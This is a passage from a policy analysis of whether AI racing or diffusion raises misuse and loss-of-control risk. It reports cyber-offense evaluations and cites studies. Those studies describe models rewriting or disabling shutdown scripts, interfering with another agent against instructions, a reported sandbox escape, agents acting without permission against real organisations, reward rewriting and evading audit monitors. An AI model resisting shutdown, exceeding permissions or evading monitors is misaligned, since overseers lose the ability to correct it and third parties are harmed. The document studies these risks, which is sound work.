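| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI lists several caveats to these figures. A mistake in the simulated network let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords. No security team was watching or responding, and a standard Windows protection was off. The network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also thinks the simulated network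 may be more secure than many real ones.

OpenAI reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra by its own methods. Its safety framework rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached it, the first OpenAI model to do so. By December OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

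Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation using tasks that involve real software and hardware, shows that the model's critical capabilities have limits. Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the top level of difficulty.

AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off. The results are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with Astra, but a better one to what its developer, or a government that obtained an unrestricted copy, could do. They are therefore directly relevant to misuse by the racers.

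They also show how little warning defenders can expect. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. July's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but September's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Few organisations are better placed than AISI to predict such an ability, yet anyone who relied on its forecast had no warning. No evidence ties this jump to racing in particular, but a faster race would make such surprises more common.

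### How long a closed frontier protects defenders

The best defence of premise 3 is that criminals cannot yet use an ability that exists only inside a laboratory. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of attempts to get round its rules, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planned to give the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first, then to a wider group of defenders. If the leaders in a race all behave like this, other defenders could get the kind of head start that Mozilla had with Mythos. Bernardi and colleagues likewise recommend that governments encourage companies to use their most advanced systems for defence while widely available ones lag behind.

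Faster progress can even help defenders. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. If open models stay six and a half months behind, the leading model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as they can when the doubling time is eight months, and about 2.5 times as long when it is five. So a defender with access to the leading model has a larger advantage over attackers using open models when progress is fast, though the lag comes from general tests and may differ for hacking.

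Only defenders who have that access and can act on what they find get the advantage, and it is temporary. Haigh estimates that open-weight models will become able to solve something like Zero Energy during 2027. That is four to 16 months after Astra's release in September 2026, and the usual lag of Chinese models suggests the early part of that range. If an organisation had no warning and needed 18 months to replace its old systems, it would be exposed for two to 14 months. The 18-month figure is invented, but it is not unusual.

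Many organisations will not use the time they have. Haigh advises them to fix known flaws within hours, disconnect old systems they can't maintain, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. He says almost none of this advice is new, so many organisations had already ignored it for years. In its November announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and said it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Attackers are not waiting for open models to catch up. ITPro reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though organisations may also have become more willing to report them.

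Restrictions by leading developers therefore give defenders a head start of months. A race reduces the warning defenders get before those months begin. It also brings more developers to the same level of ability, so the head start lasts only until the least careful of them releases a model. Defenders get no head start against the companies and governments that own the closed models.

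## How the spread of AI also raises loss-of-control risk

Diffusion can add to loss-of-control risk by increasing the number of developers, putting capable agents under weaker supervision, encouraging people to hand over decisions, and bringing AI into wars between smaller states. Premise 3 of the mapping, however, also holds that diffusion adds little to this risk. Its supporters can point out that a few laboratories have the most capable systems, which are the hardest to control, and that most of the alarming breaches of 2026 began in those laboratories.

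### More developers to restrain

Because a downloaded model is cheap to adapt, open releases let more organisations work close to the frontier. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, even though only the winner can cause one. The effect is easier to see if any developer can lose control of its own system. As an invented example, suppose each developer has an independent 1 percent chance of losing control in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 5 percent with five developers and 18 percent with twenty. If the fifteen newcomers are half as careful, with a 2 percent chance each, it rises to about 30 percent.

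Some evidence suggests that followers take less care. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave the highest overall grade to Anthropic and failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Mistral came last although the European Union leads in regulating AI safety. DeepSeek and Mistral both publish model weights. The grades partly reward transparency, however, so a secretive company may be more careful than its grade suggests.

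A careless follower can also make leading companies less cautious. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, its documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim argued that this strengthened the case for American companies to race and cut corners, since dangerous models would exist anyway. DeepSeek has since adopted its three-tier release policy, which covers loss of control.

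The spread of AI could also make it harder for everyone to stop dangerous AI development. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt such development when they choose to. The argument that the spread of AI undermines this plan has four steps.

1. Developers do not know how to control superintelligence, so the safest course is an international halt until they do. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades.
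2. A halt works only if governments can find and restrict everyone capable of dangerous development. This means monitoring specialised chips and keeping model weights and training methods secure.
3. Spreading strong models and the methods behind them increases the number of people whom governments would have to restrict, and reduces the computing power that each of them needs.
4. Diffusion therefore raises loss-of-control risk even if none of the new developers ever has an accident, because it removes a way of preventing one.

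Besides the halt, Barnett and Scher's scenarios are the government race (US National Project), the private race under light regulation (Light-Touch), and Threat of Sabotage, in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. The first three columns below come from their agenda, and the last is an inference from what each scenario requires.

| Scenario | Loss-of-control rating | What it depends on | What wider spread would do |
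|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Monitoring chips and securing weights and methods | Create more projects to find, and copies that nobody can recall |
| US National Project | High | Keeping a lead and keeping the technology from terrorists | Shorten the lead, so that the project has more reason to hurry |
| Light-Touch | High | Companies acting under few controls | Little that is new, since open release is already part of the scenario |
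| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Rivals being able to see and disrupt each other's projects | Create projects too small or numerous to watch |

Threat of Sabotage shows most clearly why the number of developers matters. Countries can monitor each other now because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to monitor the work, and Barnett and Scher doubt that this balance would last.

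The argument about a halt matters only if governments might agree to one. It is strongest against publishing the weights of near-frontier models together with the methods that produced them. A hospital that subscribes to a chatbot does not make a halt harder, and neither does a small open model that answers customers' questions. Even someone who downloads a near-frontier model needs a great deal of computing power to train its successor, so governments could still restrict many would-be developers by controlling chips.

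### Supervision outside the laboratory

Once a model leaves its developer, its safety depends partly on whoever runs it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40 percent of the relevant cases without extra guardrails, and in 12 percent with them. DeepSeek commissioned the November 2026 evaluation from Concordia, a Chinese safety organisation, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no power to change the findings.

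A downloaded model comes without the provider's filters, so the 40 percent figure is closer to what someone would get from the downloaded model with no added protection, while the 12 percent figure is closer to what a customer of the hosted service would get. Users can build their own guardrails, but they have to know they need them.

Neither figure predicts how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. Concordia AI found that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, particularly on the shutdown-resistance benchmark. The model also had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. The test is therefore evidence of a tendency to resist oversight and of how much the setting matters, but it is not evidence that people could not have stopped the model.

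Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested a later DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's public service, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When it was instructed to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. During another long task, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

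Adding one sentence removed most of the problem, cutting the rate from 39 to 2 percent. That helps careful operators, but every operator has to think of adding the sentence. The model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, in the week after its release, so many people had to get this right. The 39 percent figure also came from a hosted model, so keeping weights private does not guarantee good supervision.

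In August 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of an isolated test environment during a trial by Frontier Security, an American company. Frontier had used free software from AISI. AISI said it had no part in the trial, that Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims, and that the problems came from the way Frontier had set up the software. The model did not try to break into other companies. The incident is weak evidence about Kimi K3 itself, but if AISI is right, it is an example of a kind of mistake that becomes more common as more people run capable agents.

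Experts make such mistakes too, and the leading laboratories have had incidents of their own. In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A small company running the same agents might have nobody monitoring its data transfers.

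Some apparent loss of control is probably error. Cohere Labs, the research arm of a Canadian AI company, found that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server in Beijing in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. It also tried to fetch files from a server in Singapore without being asked. Colville reviewed follow-up studies in which several security companies reproduced the behaviour. None could rule out a backdoor, but each thought an accident more likely. Zenity Labs found no trigger for the behaviour, which a deliberate backdoor would normally have, and suspected an accident in training. Cases like this should not count as evidence that a model is working against its users, but they show that people running a model on their own machines may not know what it will attempt.

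### Why a weaker model can be a greater risk

The spread of second-rank models would matter little for loss-of-control risk if that risk rose strictly with capability. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does on 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several open-weight Chinese models. They scored each model on misaligned motive (such as seeking power or protecting itself), harm-enabling capability, and ability to evade monitoring. They then multiplied the three scores because they reasoned that control is at risk only when all three are present.

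When scores for capability, motive and evasion are multiplied together, a weaker model can come out as more dangerous than a stronger one. In an invented example, a strong model that scores 0.9 for capability, 0.2 for motive and 0.2 for evasion gets an overall score of 0.036. A weaker model that scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 gets 0.12, more than three times as much.

Huang and colleagues checked the scores against 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful aim while another model audited its actions. A case counted as a failure if the model achieved the aim and the auditor missed it. Models with higher overall scores had higher average failure rates, with a correlation of 0.84. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini had a higher failure rate because it was better at evading the monitor. Letting Qwen models reason at length before answering made them more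 capable but also strengthened their misaligned motives.

With only 13 models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about 0.54 and 0.95 by a standard calculation, and the uncertainty is probably greater because five of the models belong to the Qwen family. Huang and colleagues also built the simulated cases from the same elements as the scores, so some agreement between the cases and the scores was likely. The correlation for individual models in individual scenarios was lower, at 0.57. The study supports the more modest claim that a model's capability rank is a poor guide to how it behaves without close supervision. It doesn't show how much harm any of the 13 could do outside a simulation.

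### Handing over decisions

Passive loss of control can happen even if no model misbehaves. Suppose officials in a benefits office can properly check 200 decisions a day. If the office uses AI to make 400 decisions a day, they can check half. If cheap AI leads the office to make 20,000, they can check one in a hundred, even though nobody has dismissed or overruled them.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from single offices to whole societies.

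1. The economy, the state and culture currently serve human interests fairly well. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they have to offer people something in return.
2. AI gradually becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles. Companies and governments that refuse to use it fall behind those that do.
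3. As institutions need people less, people lose influence over them. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states can afford to ignore theirs.
4. Institutions then drift away from what people want. Where they already reward harmful behaviour, AI pursues those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that need few workers can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to restrain them.
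6. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process, and institutions that do not need them may stop providing what they need to live.

The outcome does not require any AI system to deceive or disobey anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

People who lose their work may not lose their influence. Retired people do not work, but they vote and own property, and governments pay close attention to them. People could also use AI to protect their interests. If everyone had a capable and loyal AI adviser, it could warn them that their influence was slipping and help them organise. In that case spreading AI would reduce the risk, because if only a few organisations had advanced AI, everyone else would lack this help.

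Good advice may not be enough, however, when each person's best choice harms the group. A factory owner's loyal adviser might correctly recommend replacing the workers because the factory next door is about to do the same. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI helps people make and enforce agreements faster than it gives them reasons to compete, and nobody has measured either effect.

Recent events in China are evidence both for and against the argument. The government's AI+ Initiative pushes companies in many sectors to adopt AI. But on 24 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told provincial authorities to move cautiously in labour-intensive industries and to assess the effect on employment before approving projects that could cause major job losses. Colville notes that the ruling party cares about social stability, and that companies have often found ways around laws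 protecting jobs. The State Council's order shows that a government can slow adoption when it worries about the public's reaction, but Kulveit and colleagues would expect that worry to fade once the state depended less on its people.

Gradual disempowerment would require frontier progress as well as wide adoption. Replacing most human work would take much better systems than today's, and frontier developers would probably build them first. A country that raced to build such systems but kept them out of its economy would be safer in this respect than one that adopted them everywhere, though few governments would pay for such a race and then give up the gains.

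### Wars between smaller states

Pressure to delegate to AI is probably greatest in war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* examines whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts not fought directly between great powers could make loss of control more likely or more harmful.

A government or armed group that is losing a war may have little time or money for checks, so it may deploy an AI system before anyone knows whether the system is reliable. This pressure matters only if safer systems are noticeably slower or less capable, and commanders also have reason to want predictable weapons. In a long conflict, a weakened state may also use AI to replace missing officials and analysts, which would give a misaligned system more information and authority to use for its own aims. If the system assists officials instead of replacing them, the risk could rise less or even fall.

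War also makes AI failures harder to notice and stop. When many AI systems and people from opposing sides interact, observers may be unable to tell which system caused a failure, or unable to reach that system. But AI could also improve battlefield monitoring.

The paper calls this the most speculative part of its analysis. It gives rough probability judgements for great-power war and terrorism but not for loss of control, because even rough numbers would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. The argument also depends on smaller states and armed groups obtaining systems capable enough to pose a serious loss-of-control risk. They might get them from open releases or from great powers that test weapons in other countries' wars. In the second case, racing would have contributed at least as much to the risk as diffusion.

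### Whether trailing models are too weak to matter

Supporters of premise 3 can reply that the models that spread are mostly behind the frontier. If people lost control of one, it could do only limited harm, and defenders with stronger systems could contain it.

Government tests support the first part of this reply. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on some tests the company had not reported. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar gap in hacking. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average,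 while the best American models reached step 28.5. In tests on 41 real software flaws, it never took full control of the target program, while the best models did so about 20 times.

For now, this is a good answer to the worry about poor supervision. A model that rewrites its own shutdown script and cannot copy itself elsewhere causes trouble for its operator but is little threat to anyone else. However, the gap only delays the risk. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after any model first did so. Containing a system also requires finding it. AISI stopped its own agents quickly because they were running on its computers, whereas a downloaded model may be running on machines that defenders can't identify.

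The reply only partly answers the worry about extra developers. A company eight months behind is unlikely to be the first to build something that nobody can stop. But if the leaders halted and the followers did not, the followers would catch up, perhaps in about eight months, or more slowly if much of their progress comes from copying the leaders.

The weakness of trailing models is less reassuring about war, because a mediocre system with authority over weapons can still kill people. It also doesn't answer the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*, except that people are less likely to hand important decisions to a system they consider weak. A model only needs to be good enough at a particular job for an office to stop checking its work, and many trailing models will soon be good enough for many jobs.

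### Whether openness helps people find faults

DeepSeek argues that publishing weights lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves and helps others build safety tools, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The Qwen case supports this. Cohere Labs was running the model on its own systems when it noticed the attempts to reach Alibaba's servers, and several other companies then checked the finding. If only Alibaba had been able to run the model, outsiders might never have seen the attempts.

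Outsiders can do much of this work without the weights, however. Concordia and Fangcun both tested DeepSeek's models through its online service. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders study a model's internal workings, run it in isolation and test it without the provider's filters.

Developers also cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, whereas a provider that finds a fault in a hosted model can correct it for every user at once. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that researchers found could produce sexual abuse images of children. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

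Openness is therefore most useful against poor supervision, if operators hear about faults and act on them. It may also help newer developers learn from others' mistakes, though the same published details can help them build stronger systems. Where governments use AI to make decisions about citizens, giving independent researchers access could slow passive loss of control by showing people which decisions should be reviewed. Openness helps least in war, because armies keep their systems secret and have reason to hide failures from the enemy.

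## Weighing the two risks

If racing also raises misuse risk and diffusion also raises loss-of-control risk, a government can't choose between them just by deciding which risk worries it more. It has to add up each strategy's effects on both risks, which requires a common measure.

Most comparisons start from expected harm, the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. A government also needs to know whether people could recover, whether smaller incidents would come first and give it time to respond, and how good the evidence is for the estimates of chance and damage. All of these are hard to judge for misuse or loss of control as a whole, because each risk covers very different kinds of events.

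### How severity varies within each risk

For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Their estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the figure they used for human extinction.

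Stix and colleagues separate three degrees of loss of control by how much harm they do. A deviation does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, as when a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. They based that figure on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. Bounded loss of control starts above that figure, and strict loss of control means a permanent catastrophe such as extinction.

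Misuse has a similar range of severity, from fraudulent letters to a deliberate pandemic. The Belfer Center's $1 billion threshold for a major AI-enabled terrorist attack is close to the upper limit for a deviation. The worst outcomes also overlap. Of the 12 loss-of-control scenarios, two are engineered pandemics and two are attacks on critical infrastructure, and both kinds of event are also among the main fears about misuse. A given pathogen is equally deadly whether a terrorist or an AI system releases it. Severity is therefore a reason to rank one risk above the other only if that risk is more likely to reach the top of the scale.

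Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction, but Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may have inflated its share. Their chart is also easy to misread because it uses a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100. A $30 billion loss scores about 71, while extinction, a loss some 18,000 times larger, scores 100. They use the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so the chart doesn't distinguish a costly disaster that ends quickly from one that nobody can stop. They give no probabilities, and they leave out the gradual loss of human influence because it is too uncertain to price.

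### What the probability estimates measure

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

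Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that his 10 percent estimate was his own view, not an official Anthropic estimate, and that he later described the risk from today's models as low. Nearly all of the 10 percent therefore concerns systems that nobody has built.

Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that journalists and other non-technical people will take a stated probability of extinction from AI for an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one, so Gold is right that the figure has no track record. But no forecast of human extinction could have one, since nobody would be left to check it. A rule that excludes forecasts without a track record would exclude this one even if the true chance were 50 percent.

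*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of the Knight First Amendment Institute's published series, argues that a well-founded probability needs either many similar past events, as insurers have for car accidents, or a precise model, as poker players have of their game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Some kinds of misuse present the same problem. Analysts can draw on many past cyberattacks, but attacks with biological weapons are so rare that estimates of the risk of a deliberate pandemic are also largely judgement.

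Even good estimates would often measure different things. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would then become more than ten times faster within five years. These forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and how quickly things will change afterwards matter for both risks but measure neither. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues measured how much AI helped novices in a laboratory, so turning its result into a chance of attack would require knowing how many people want to try. Hubinger's estimate covers only human extinction, so comparing it with the chance of a terrorist attack that kills 50 people would be meaningless.

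A government choosing a strategy also needs to know how much each strategy would change the chance of a disaster. Hubinger's 10 percent is a total for the world as he expects it to develop. A government cannot learn from it whether a slower race would lower the figure to 9 percent or 1 percent.

### How good the evidence for loss of control is

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, Risto Uuk and colleagues examined how well 19 studies support the claim that AI systems have eight properties that researchers think would contribute to loss of control. They did not estimate a probability.

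Three of them scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. A study with an insufficient score on any of these counted as "speculative". If most of its scores were cautionary, its finding counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on its direction. A finding could be rated highly plausible or highly implausible only if most of the study's scores were reasonable. The team then combined the ratings for each property, and repeated the exercise as if the raters had been stricter or more generous.

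| Property | What it means | Stricter rating | Published rating | More generous rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning, using tools and pursuing goals without help | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong aim that happened to work in training | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
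| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the way training rewards it | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and, for example, whether it is in a test | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
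| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to achieve something | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible". They stress that the label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. A weakly plausible event could be very unlikely, or it could be very likely if the existing experiments are poor.

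Many of the doubts are about how artificial the experiments are. Lynch and colleagues tested 16 major models for resistance to shutdown, but in a scenario where only a harmful act would let them keep pursuing their goal. A model that chose the harmful act might have been protecting itself or just solving the problem it was given. Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that became progressively easier to cheat at, and a few of the models then rewrote their own reward. This happened less than 1 percent of the time and may depend on an unusual kind of training, but further training did not eliminate it.

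The assessment has its own weaknesses. The raters chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, and they saw some of the same AI-generated critiques of the studies, so their scores were not fully independent. Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. The studies cover models only up to mid-2025, and at least one rating may be out of date. The raters judged situational awareness weakly implausible, but in 2026 both Concordia AI and Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek's models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested.

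Uuk and colleagues also warn regulators against requiring the same standard of evidence for every risk. Loss of control has a more complicated chain of causes than most misuse, so the evidence for it may look weaker even if it is just as dangerous. Some experiments, such as letting a model escape to see whether it can, would also be irresponsible to run, so realistic evidence of the most dangerous behaviour may never exist.

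The warning is reasonable, but research on misuse faces a similar limit. Letting volunteers make a deadly virus would be irresponsible, so Hong and colleagues gave theirs substitute tasks. If weak evidence could never count against a risk, no experiment could reduce concern about it. Uuk and colleagues avoid this mistake, because their method allows for negative findings and produced one. They also tell regulators not to divert resources from risks with better evidence.

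### A small chance of extinction against a likelier disaster

The numbers in this comparison and the next are invented. Suppose that over ten years there is a 10 percent chance that someone uses AI to cause a disaster that kills 10 million people, and a 0.1 percent chance that people lose control of AI and it kills all 8 billion.

| Invented event | Chance in ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
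|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse disaster | 10% | 10 million | 1 million |
| Extinction after loss of control | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |

The misuse disaster is a hundred times as likely, but extinction causes eight times as many expected deaths. Expected deaths from the two are equal when the chance of extinction is 1 in 8,000. At 0.01 percent, extinction would cause 800,000 expected deaths, and misuse would be the larger risk. At 10 percent, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, extinction would cause 800 million expected deaths, 80 times as many as a misuse disaster that was certain to happen.

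So the ranking depends on whether the chance of extinction is above or below 1 in 8,000, and no known method can measure it that precisely. A government that ignores extinction risk because the estimates are unreliable is in effect assuming the chance is well below 1 in 8,000, which it can't support either.

The comparison also depends on whether the harm is reversible and whether there will be a warning. After a disaster that kills 10 million people, the survivors can rebuild and change the rules. Extinction leaves no survivors and prevents future people from being born. If a government counts those future people and puts the total loss at 100 billion lives, extinction is the larger expected loss at any chance above 1 in 100,000. A warning would lower the misuse risk if smaller attacks came first and governments responded well enough to halve the chance of the big one. The misuse disaster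 would then cause 500,000 expected deaths instead of 1 million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the two risks would be equal at a 1 in 16,000 chance of extinction.

Misuse could also end in extinction. If there were a 0.01 percent chance that a deliberately released pathogen killed everyone, that would add 800,000 expected deaths from misuse. Anyone who gives extinction special weight should therefore give it the same weight in both columns of the grid.

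### Filling in the grid

The same method shows how much the cross-effects matter. Suppose a government must choose between diffusion and racing, and each raises only the risk the mapping assigns to it. Suppose also that diffusion adds 10 percentage points to the chance of the misuse disaster, and racing adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The second pair of rows in the table adds modest cross-effects.

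| Invented case | Added chance of misuse disaster | Added chance of extinction | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no cross-effect | 10 points | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Racing, no cross-effect | 0 | 0.01 points | 800,000 |
| Diffusion, with cross-effect | 10 points | 0.001 points | 1,080,000 |
| Racing, with cross-effect | 4 points | 0.01 points | 1,200,000 |

Racing is the less dangerous strategy without cross-effects, but diffusion is less dangerous with them. The mapping of diffusion to misuse risk and racing to loss-of-control risk still holds with cross-effects, both along the rows of the grid and down its columns. A government could therefore accept the mapping completely and still pick the more dangerous strategy.

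If diffusion raised the chance of extinction by 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, it would cause 1,240,000 expected deaths, and racing would again be less dangerous.

People with strong views about extinction get clearer answers, though not always the ones they might expect. If someone agrees with Hubinger and thinks that racing adds a percentage point to the chance of extinction and diffusion adds a tenth as much, then diffusion causes 8 million expected deaths through loss of control and 1 million through misuse. That person should oppose racing, but should also fear diffusion mainly because of loss of control, which contradicts the claim that spreading AI mainly raises misuse risk.

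For someone who thinks the chance of extinction is zero, only misuse matters. Racing adds 4 points to that risk and diffusion adds 10, so on these numbers they should prefer racing. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptics who want AI to be widely available, so they have to dispute the 10-point figure. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that misuse risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and that society can shift that balance. If wider access to defensive tools cut diffusion's figure from 10 points to 3, diffusion would be the safer choice for them.

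### Putting irreversible harm first

One position gives priority to irreversible harm. Rendall and colleagues note that losing a race and stumbling into a war are familiar dangers of arms competition, but that losing control of superintelligence is a new one that could threaten human survival. Governments have learned from accidents, epidemics and wars because people survived them, but after a permanent loss of control there would be no chance to try again. Uuk and colleagues add that evidence can improve later but irreversible harm can't be repaired, so they favor steady investment in testing, without alarm or complacency.

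Stix and colleagues argue that loss of control will remain a danger even if researchers solve the alignment problem. They expect governments and companies to keep giving AI systems more access and authority because it benefits them. Eventually the systems will have enough of both that a single failure, even an ordinary malfunction, could cause loss of control. Society would then have to keep preventing it for as long as it relied on such systems. If the annual chance were 0.5 percent, for example, the chance over a century would be about 39 percent. The argument includes no estimate of the annual chance, however, and misuse risk would accumulate in the same way for as long as people could use AI to make a pathogen.

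If extinction counts as an infinite loss, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs any finite disaster, however certain. The calculation also can't help choose between policies, because every policy, even a complete halt to AI development, leaves some chance of extinction and so counts as infinitely bad. Narayanan and Kapoor mention such absurd results as one reason to distrust cost-benefit analysis here.

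A government can avoid this by treating extinction as a very large but finite loss, and by acting only on dangers for which there is some evidence. That makes the position more reasonable but less distinctive, because the government then has to decide, like everyone else, how large the loss is and how much evidence is enough.

### Putting proven harms first

Narayanan and Kapoor would give priority to harms that society already understands. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no observation today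 could show that it is zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risk of catastrophic misalignment to prove unfounded, like the risk from an asteroid that further observation shows will miss Earth. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so one that took its instructions too literally would fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws to do so, its owners would shut it down long before it could threaten anyone. They treat deception as an engineering problem and argue that AI also makes deception easier to detect.

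They also argue that in a race between countries, a careless government bears the consequences of its carelessness, because a civilian AI failure mostly harms the country that used the system. They compare civilian AI with nuclear power, which never produced an arms race as nuclear weapons did. They leave military AI out of the comparison.

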